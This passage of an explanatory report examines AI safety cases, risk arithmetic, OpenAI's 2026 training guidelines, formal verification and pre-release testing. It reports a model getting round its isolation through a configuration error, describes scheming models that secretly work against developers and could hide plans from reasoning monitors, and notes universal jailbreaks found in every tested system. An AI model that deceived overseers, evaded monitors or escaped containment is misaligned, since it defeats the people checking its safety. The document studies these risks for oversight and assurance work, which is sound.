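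A deference argument is for systems that people can no longer judge for themselves. The developer relies on AI advisers that have a record of credible judgement and that conclude the system is safe. The argument would fail if the advisers shared a flaw with the system, perhaps because both were trained in similar ways. It becomes more useful as capability grows, since human reviewers can follow less and less, but it is only as strong as the evidence that the advisers are honest and competent. At some point, people must have checked an adviser without an AI's help.

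A real safety case would combine several kinds of argument. The small case for GPT-6 Cyber uses a trustworthiness argument for the model's conduct and a control argument for the monitoring. Its sub-claim about damage concerns the resilience of the outside world. Most of the evidence for such arguments comes from tests, though mathematical proof might provide it for a few well-defined components.

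### Cases written after the fact

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In their view, the AI version is an argument, made after development, that a system is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. In engineering, the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They give the example of an aircraft engine. Engineers test how it withstands a bird strike, but that is one step among many, and the engine is safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the likelihood of physical harm.

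For an AI model, this would mean identifying the hazards before training starts and changing the plan in response. A developer might alter the training to limit what the model learns about chemical and biological weapons. Managers might decide not to build a proposed architecture because it would hide the model's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because a choice at one stage affects the risks at the next. They question a suggestion that a developer's culture and training matter only for less capable systems, and argue that these may matter more as the system becomes more powerful and harder to understand.

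The criticism is fair to most of the published sketches, although Buhl and colleagues did mention that some industries start the case before the system exists. But it has a limit, because design decisions are weaker evidence in AI than in aviation. An engineer who chooses a turbine blade knows fairly well how it will behave, while a developer who removes documents from a training set has only a rough idea of what the finished model will be unable to do. A safety case for AI therefore has to rely more on tests. Still, reviewers can learn things from a record of the training that tests may miss, such as whether the scoring rewarded forbidden shortcuts.

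The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft with a long record of apparently safe flight. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaked fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct. Modifications made decades earlier had created the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005 that should have caught this kind of hazard.

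Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what their authors already believe. An AI developer with a popular model and a clean test record could easily make the same mistake, even though its model has been in service for far less than 30 years.

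Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of setting out to demonstrate safety. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers of AI systems should read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence and others considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who devised risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That is a good reason not to call the idea established practice, but a written argument against release could still be useful to a reviewer who otherwise hears only from the developer.

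### How much to doubt the argument

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case did not know that its argument was flawed. A careful reader should allow for the possibility of undetected flaws in any safety case, and simple arithmetic shows how much difference this makes.

Take an argument with ten premises, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

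0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A reader who finds every step convincing should therefore conclude that the whole argument has about a 60% chance of being sound. To raise that to 95%, each premise would need about a 99.5% chance of being true. These figures assume that the premises are independent, which they seldom are in a real case. If the premises tend to be true or false together, the 60% figure could be as high as 95%, and however they are connected, it cannot fall below 50%. If a premise is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to think the system is safe, but the system is not necessarily dangerous.

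One remedy is to make arguments shorter. Another is to build two separate arguments, each enough to justify the conclusion. If each has a 60% chance of being sound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, provided they do not share a premise or an oversight.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), worked out what this kind of doubt does to very small probabilities. One of their examples was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator for which physicists had calculated a minute risk of catastrophe. They pointed out that a calculated risk applies only if the calculation is sound, so that

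total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is unsound × risk if it is unsound).

Suppose a developer argues that the risk of disaster is 1 in a million. The argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and in that event the risk would be 1%. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what the developer claims. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the developer refined the argument until the claimed risk was 1 in a billion, the total would hardly move. If outside review cut the chance of a mistake to 0.1%, the total would drop to about 1 in 90,000. At this level of risk, checking the argument does far more good than lowering the number at the end of it.

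The result depends heavily on the risk that remains if the argument fails. For a system that could do little damage, that risk might be 1 in 100,000, and the total would stay close to 1 in a million. For a system with dangerous abilities, it might well be 1% or higher. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million would then require a chance of error below 1 in 100,000, even if the argued risk were zero. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident in an argument about a new kind of system.

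### Greenblatt's case against expecting high assurance

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce strong safety cases for the AI systems where they matter most, which are those better than the best human experts at virtually any intellectual work that can be done remotely. He counted a safety case as high-assurance if it made an auditable argument that a company's total contribution to existential risk, over its whole lifetime, is below about 0.25%. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing such a case if they build these systems within four years.

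One of Greenblatt's reasons is that the developer would have to protect the model's weights from theft by the world's most capable intelligence services, even in their highest-priority operations. He thought no company was likely to manage that in four years, especially without severely reducing its productivity.

The rest concerns scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt thought scheming fairly likely before seeing any evidence, and doubted that known tests could rule it out. He gave about a 15% chance that the evidence would turn out very favourable, and even then he would put the probability of scheming at about 3%. Getting from 3% to 0.25% requires roughly a twelvefold reduction. A control argument might provide most of that, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible without making the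 company uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that a fourfold reduction would be.

He also considered whether earlier AI systems could do the missing research. On optimistic assumptions, a year with systems that triple the pace of research and another with systems that multiply it by ten might add six years of effective research time. About five of those years would come from the more powerful systems, and the company would first need to make a case that those systems were not sabotaging the work.

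Greenblatt did not expect a company that lacked a high-assurance case to stop. A pause would have to last many years, and the company would lose its place at the frontier unless a government or an agreement made every major developer pause. He thought a relatively responsible company should often carry on, since it could use its systems to reduce the danger from others. He estimated that companies would probably continue even if they believed they were causing a 5% existential risk each year. He therefore preferred plain risk analysis to work aimed at safety cases. He argued that a test capable of supporting a safety case is of little use if nobody would act on a bad result.

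Feakins and colleagues reply to his related complaint that safety cases distort thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They say a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development, so his complaint applies to the AI version, which they also criticise. Their reply answers the charge that safety cases distort thinking, but it doesn't make security or scheming easier to deal with.

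Buhl and colleagues defend safety cases on more practical grounds. Writing out the argument helps a developer and its reviewers find gaps in a risk assessment, which is useful even when the conclusion falls well short of high assurance. Greenblatt accepted a similar view. He thought a case for a 5% risk would be more feasible, though still likely to need the strongest security, and he conceded that a company might use safety cases to direct its own safety work.

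Some of Greenblatt's observations about companies are out of date. He wrote that few had publicly said it might ever be right to slow down for safety. In November 2026 OpenAI said that it was pacing the development and release of its models, and that new requirements, including safety cases, were slowing its releases. By then it had paused training and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body. These events make Greenblatt's picture of companies that will not wait look too simple, but they don't refute his main prediction. The pauses lasted days or weeks rather than the years he had in mind, and OpenAI itself says it cannot yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation.

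### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving its own agents, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. They apply only to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover using a model inside the company or releasing it to customers.

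The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers should use both people and AI agents to find faulty training tasks, and should adjust the scoring programs to penalise a model for exploiting a task's flaws. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of test recognition that blocks further progress. The scoring programs should not have access to the model's written reasoning. If training rewarded reasoning that looked good, a model could learn to leave out its real plans, and the reasoning would no longer be useful for monitoring.

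For containment, OpenAI wants teams to attack their own isolated environments repeatedly, using partly trained versions of the model, and to close the gaps they find. Records of agents' actions should go into storage that nobody can alter. Monitoring should miss few cases of known kinds of misbehaviour, and urgent alerts should go to a person on call. If nobody acknowledges an alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

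*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of how people are to use safety cases. Once a safety case is complete, a colleague writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in it and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI's internal oversight bodies, such as its Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run.

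The senior leader of a run is responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. After a serious misalignment incident, researchers should run experiments to find out which part of the training produced the behaviour. OpenAI should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. The paper reports that the company was still putting these rules into practice and expected to revise them.

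The dissent does much of what the risk case was meant to do. It might have helped with the Nimrod, where nobody had the job of arguing that the aircraft was dangerous. The guidelines also partly meet the York researchers' demand for evidence from development, because they require a record of training tasks and scoring. But they still treat reinforcement learning separately from everything before and after it.

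OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A more capable model may behave in ways its predecessor never did, so evidence about the old model supports only limited conclusions about the new one.

The blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the power to stop a run does not rest with one level of management, and would count attempted misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. Under Buhl and colleagues' definition, a safety case must explain why the developer's practices leave an acceptable level of risk, so a checklist of good practices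 is not enough. A team could follow all of OpenAI's guidelines without making that argument.

By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is to complement the cases. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against its intentions. It will examine four claims:

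- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Together these claims come close to a trustworthiness argument. The claim about incentives draws on how OpenAI trained the models, which is the kind of evidence Feakins and colleagues want. The claims about tests and internal use rest on an absence of observed problems, so their strength depends on the claim about detection. If a model could plan subversion without revealing it in its reasoning, that absence would be much weaker evidence that the model had never tried.

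## Proving safety before a system is built or run

**Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property on every input it could receive. It can rule out a misbehaviour, provided that someone can state exactly what that misbehaviour is, whereas tests and monitoring can show only that nobody has seen it.

### A proof about a very small program

Suppose a network that recognises cats should output a probability, but sometimes outputs a number such as 1.3. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) suggest passing the output through a clipping function, which returns 0 for numbers below 0, 1 for numbers above 1, and any other number unchanged.

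The property to prove is that the function's result always lies between 0 and 1. A tester would try many values of x and check the results. But if x is a 64-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. The proof needs only three cases. The result is 0 when x is below 0 and 1 when x is above 1. Otherwise, x is already between 0 and 1, and the function returns it unchanged.

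Even this proof assumes that the input is a number. The function can also receive a special value called "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any comparison with this value comes out false, so neither of the first two rules applies and the function returns it unchanged.

For larger programs, engineers write the property in a formal language, and a person or a computer searches for a proof. A separate program, the proof checker, then confirms every step. Checking is mechanical, even though finding a proof can be extremely hard. The checker may need only a few hundred lines of code, so people can trust the result without trusting or understanding whatever found the proof. This makes formal verification attractive for AI, because an untrusted model can do the searching.

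In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a small success with a neural network that had learned to add numbers by an unknown method. An automated tool extracted the method as ordinary code. Tegmark's group then used Dafny, a language for formal verification, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. This property was easy to state because addition has an exact mathematical definition.

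### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. The 17 researchers, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that a developer supply three things with the system. A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

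In a simple example, the world model describes a water tank that holds 100 litres and starts below that level. Each minute in this model, a neural network opens a valve that lets in up to 10 litres, while customers draw off any amount. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Nobody understands how the network makes its choices, so an engineer adds a backup controller that shuts the valve whenever the level is above 90 litres.

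If the level is 90 litres or less at the start of a minute, at most 10 litres can come in, so the level ends at 100 or below. If the level is above 90, the valve is shut and the level cannot rise. A tank that is not overflowing now will therefore not be overflowing a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that. Whatever the network does, the tank will never overflow as long as the tank and valve behave as described.

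For a less predictable system, the guarantee would be a limit on probability, such as "less than 5 in 10 million per year, given this world model". A developer could compare that directly with a risk budget.

The world model has to be detailed enough to express the harm in question, and it has to account for ignorance as well as chance. When people's actions can't be forecast, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing every possible action and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The tank model handles customers this way, with no forecast of how much water they will use. The specification should reflect society's choice about acceptable risk. It should also be possible to satisfy completely, so that the system has no reason to keep pursuing a higher score.

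If the model may be wrong, the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system will meet the specification. When ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% over 100 steps and 37% over 10,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of their levels.

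| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
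| Verifier (0 to 10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. A Level 8 verifier can be stopped at any time and still give a limit on how much it has left unchecked. Level 9 requires a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. Automated red-teaming, in which software searches for inputs that make the system fail, reaches only Level 4 or 5. A system can mix levels, such as by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser model of the people around it.

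### What researchers have built

The best evidence that proof can improve security in practice comes from ordinary software. In its HACMS programme, the American defence research agency DARPA used formally verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, on real machines such as a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attack by red teams. But Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the effort of proving software correct has historically grown too fast as systems get larger. Proving seL4's core correct took roughly 20 person-years, though it has only about 8,700 lines of C code.

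Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The work began in mid-2024. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against a specification before they take effect.

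In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI, and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have funded none of the applicants. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

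One reason for this, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, is that rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both peaceful and harmful uses might not become openly available. This limits any gatekeeper, which protects people only from systems that someone has put behind it. In May 2026 Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. In practice this means proving that software can withstand attack, which defends against AI in general but gives no assurance about any particular model.

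By December 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The projects are meant to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software as large and complex as industry uses, so they are not yet evidence that it can. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Proving things about a neural network itself is harder. Suppose an artificial neuron receives two inputs, a and b, and outputs 2a − b, or zero if that is negative. If both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so calculating those two extremes covers every possible input in that range. But the method loses precision as neurons feed into one another. If a later neuron receives two copies of this output and subtracts one from the other, the true answer is always zero, but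 a calculation that uses only the ranges gives anything from −0.6 to 0.6. After many layers, the calculated range may be too wide to prove anything useful.

An exact method has to consider which neurons are on and which are off. With 300 neurons there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the problem still gets harder quickly as the network grows.

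The evidence on how far formal verification has got is thin. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned and undated online overview, puts the limit for verifying local robustness and Lipschitz constants at about a million neurons in specialised cases. A network is locally robust at a particular image if no sufficiently small change to the image alters the network's answer. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Both properties are useful, but a network that gives every image the same label would have them too, and they fall far short of showing that a model will not help to build a weapon.

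Neural certificates avoid some of the difficulty. A classic certificate is a quantity that can only fall as a system runs, like the energy of a marble settling in a bowl. Such a quantity shows that the system will stay stable. People may be unable to work one out by hand for a complicated controller, but a second neural network can learn one. A checker then confirms that the learned quantity has the required property, which is much easier than finding the quantity. Ammann considers certificates promising for systems such as power grids, whose state at least has a precise mathematical description.

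### Why no checker can judge every program

Some researchers think there is a mathematical barrier to proving a system safe before it is built or run. Their argument begins with the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem in every case.

Suppose a program called Halts could always correctly predict whether any program will stop on a given input. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's code and uses Halts to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own code. Contrary runs forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When Contrary is run on its own code, it does the opposite of what Halts predicts, which contradicts the assumption that Halts is always correct.

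Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which they published in a journal in 2021, apply this result to harm. Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can always determine whether running a given program on a given input will hurt people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in complete isolation and then does something that hurts people.
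3. T cannot hurt anyone by itself, so HaltHarm is harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever.
4. By asking Harm about HaltHarm, someone could therefore find out whether T stops, without running either program.
5. Turing proved that no program can find this out for every T and I. Harm therefore cannot exist.

Containment here means blocking a program if it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. A perfect containment program would have to solve the problem that Harm was supposed to solve, so it cannot exist either.

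Henry Rice had proved a more general theorem in 1953. It covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever outputs the letter X. No procedure can decide such a property correctly for every program. The proof uses the same trick. Given a program Q that outputs X, one can write a new program that runs T on I without printing anything and then behaves like Q. The new program outputs X exactly when T stops on I, so a perfect test for X would solve the halting problem. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which can be found by counting the lines.

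### From "no universal checker" to "no safe AI"

These theorems show that every checker that always gives an answer will be wrong about some program, and they imply that any fixed method of proof will fail to certify some harmless programs. But a checker or proof method with these limits may still work on the programs people want to run.

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues has since come to illustrate the difference. They discuss "busy beavers", the programs that write the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of the same size. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, but researchers had not managed to analyse about 40 others of that size, so nobody could be sure it was the best. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with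 a machine-checked proof, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

A checker can also return "not proved", and a gatekeeper can block every program that gets this result. If its proofs are sound and its definition of harm is right, the gatekeeper lets no harmful program run. It will also block some harmless programs, so it does not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires it to let all harmless programs run. Blocking every program would be safe but useless. The theorem doesn't establish how much useful work a practical gatekeeper of this kind would block, which is an engineering question.

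Developers can improve their chances of proving a system safe by building one that is easy to prove things about. Melo and colleagues start with a finite set of parts that have the desired property and a finite set of ways to combine them that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. Their main example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so any finite stack of layers must stop. An AI agent may keep calling a model indefinitely, but a developer can limit the number of calls.

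Once a system is guaranteed to stop, a filter can check its output. Melo and colleagues propose a judge function that approves or rejects each output, and a harmless default that replaces any rejected output. Everything the combined system outputs then meets the judge's criteria, even if nobody understands the network. However, the checking takes time, and the default may be less useful. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

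Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the proposal to use restricted programs. They accept that formal verification works for such programs, giving train scheduling as an example, but doubt that it would help with a superintelligence, which they expect to be able to run any program and to take the state of the world as its input. They argue that machines built to tackle epidemics or poverty could not do their work under the restrictions. This argument is a judgement about usefulness and is not part of the theorem. It is weak for software, because an unrestricted AI can write a program along with a proof, and the checker needs to examine only those. It is stronger for advice about an epidemic, since nobody can define exactly what makes such advice safe.

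Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He cites the containment theorem but notes that it covers only arbitrary programs, and he also relies on other researchers' doubts that anyone could keep a powerful system confined. He adds that control has logical limits, since an AI ordered to "Disobey!" cannot comply without disobeying the order. More practically, an AI that follows orders literally can do damage that nobody wanted, while one that acts on its own view of what people need takes the decision away from them. In his view, those who build such systems should have to show that control is possible, and nobody has done so.

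The paradox proves little, because a human clerk cannot obey "Disobey!" either, and employers still manage to direct clerks. People need a system to follow a limited set of orders, above all the order to stop. Literal obedience does conflict with independent judgement, but the conflict is a matter of degree, and a valve needs a different balance from a medical adviser. Yampolskiy's demand that developers justify their systems is reasonable, and it is how safety cases work. But the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. Mathematics of this kind also cannot settle whether people could in practice keep a far more capable system within its limits.

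*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a similar conclusion from the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel, arguing that any AI powerful enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. Even if that is true, guarantees may still be possible, just as a chess referee can reject an illegal move without being able to predict a grandmaster's next one. Robin Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves them quickly in every case. Engineers still solve large NP-complete problems every day, because the cases they meet are often not the hardest ones.

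Steve Omohundro, who with Tegmark has argued for provably safe systems, replies to all these arguments in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He writes that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design their systems to be verifiable.

### When the proof is right and people still come to harm

The proof about the water tank contains no mistakes, but it could still mislead the tank's owners. The world model could be wrong. If the valve lets in 12 litres a minute instead of 10, a tank at 90 litres will overflow. The specification could also miss a harm. It forbids only overflowing, so a network that never opened the valve would satisfy it while a hospital ran out of water. An engineer can fix both problems by measuring the valve's flow and adding a minimum water level to the specification, because a few numbers describe everything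 that matters about a tank.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the most serious threats from AI are nothing like this. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. He adds that self-driving cars come with no guarantee against crashing, despite large investments and extensive use of formal methods.

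Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dickson argues that to prove a new DNA sequence could not harm anyone, a verifier would need to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, estimates in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

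A reader of Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues made a much narrower claim with their example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A developer could define the forbidden sequences and prove that the machine will not make them, without simulating a body. The reply is fair, and such a machine would be worth having, but it would protect people only against pathogens that someone had thought to define. It would not cover the highly dangerous new threats that OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology concerns.

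The same difficulty arises in software, even though engineers can know every detail of a program. Another participant in the discussion with Omohundro distinguishes between proving that a program is secure and proving that it is no danger to others. The first task concerns one program, whose authors can specify how it should behave. The second also involves other systems. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown flaw in a database server on the other side of the world. To prove that a program would never send those requests, the verifier would need to know about every flaw in every system the program could reach. In response, Omohundro proposes concentrating on protecting infrastructure from attack, an approach ARIA has also taken.

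Proving that a chatbot will never talk people into harming themselves or others is difficult at every stage. The world model would have to describe how a message changes its reader's mind, and Dickson points out that the developer cannot know who will read it, since a user may post the reply online or put it in a speech. The developer also cannot allow for anything readers might do, as was possible with the tank's customers, because somebody might conceivably react badly to almost any message and the verifier would block nearly all of them.

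The specification is no easier to write. A developer might forbid false statements, but a chatbot can mislead people with true ones by leaving out the context. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot should never give advice it believes to be harmful, but note that nobody can reliably extract beliefs from an opaque model. They also warn that a convenient proxy for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it. A developer could still prove a narrower property, such as that the chatbot cannot contact anyone who has not written to it first. That would limit how many people it reaches, but it could still harm those who write to it.

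Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also reason that an AI able to carry out elaborate and dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. The first argument is convincing. The second is weaker, because an AI's picture of the world might exist only in billions of weights that nobody can read, and because a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work, not just the one an attacker needs.

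Better AI will probably not remove this gap. Dickson accepted that it would help find proofs, and ARIA's decision to stop training specialised models suggests that general models are improving faster than its researchers had expected. But Dickson doubted that AI would soon help as much with describing the world or deciding what counts as harm. Ammann is far more optimistic about formal methods but agrees about where the difficulty lies. She writes that as machines take over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit with great care. Part of ARIA's programme is developing ways to help them do this, such as showing them unexpected cases that a specification would allow.

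Dickson and Ammann also agree that a buyer needs reason to believe that a proof applies to the system they are buying. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the company is running the model it verified. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require continual inspection, and that AI companies are unlikely to grant the necessary access.

Tegmark would make it illegal to sell artificial general intelligence without a quantitative limit on its risk, much as regulators require for medicines. If the limit had to come from a proof about everything the system might do, the law would amount to a ban, because nobody can write the specification that such a proof needs. For now, proof is more useful for individual parts of a safety case. In the safety case for GPT-6 Cyber, a developer might prove that the software connecting the model to the network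 sends traffic only to addresses that a customer has authorised. This would not show that the customer was entitled to authorise them, or that the traffic was harmless when it arrived. The proof would also have to cover how people set up the software. OpenAI's research model got round its isolation on 20 September 2026 through a configuration error, which a proof that assumed the configuration was correct would not have prevented.

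## Testing a system before release

When developers cannot prove that a model is safe, they run it and watch what it does. They use four main kinds of test, roughly in the following order as the model approaches release.

**Capability evaluations** measure what a model is able to do. Testers give it a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and usually switch off its safeguards so that refusals don't hide its ability. A failure shows only that these testers could not bring out the ability with the tools, prompts and budget they had. A success proves that the model has the ability, but only under the conditions of the test. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but the testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, which confines such code in ordinary use.

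**Behavioural tests** examine what a model does when it could do otherwise. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Cyber, for example, the model could have attacked a service outside its task. Testers may also imitate a particular workplace. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes a simulation of how a model might behave while helping with research inside an AI company. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such results are evidence of how often a model misbehaves in situations like those tested.

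**Red-teaming** is a deliberate search for failures. Testers attack the model or its safeguards and change their methods whenever one doesn't work. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would run into it. Anthropic advises caution about its own frequency estimates because it searched for interesting failures and often used details tailored to the models under test. If red-teamers find nothing, the value of that result depends on their skill and effort. Skilled testers usually do find something. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that by December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak (a way past the safeguards that works for many kinds of request) in every system it had tested, although finding them was getting harder.

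**Uplift trials** measure whether a model helps people do harm. One group works with the model and another without it, usually on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and the difference in their success is the uplift. These trials come closer than other tests to measuring real harm, but they are slow and expensive, and their results may not apply to people with more skill than the participants.

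These results can support a claim that a system is safe only if someone explains how. The LessWrong essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for usually omitting this explanation, even when their models score highly on tests of dangerous abilities. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and defend the assumptions, some of them statistical, that their tests rely on.

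### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a model fails on a fraction p of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When p is small,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million requires about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure.

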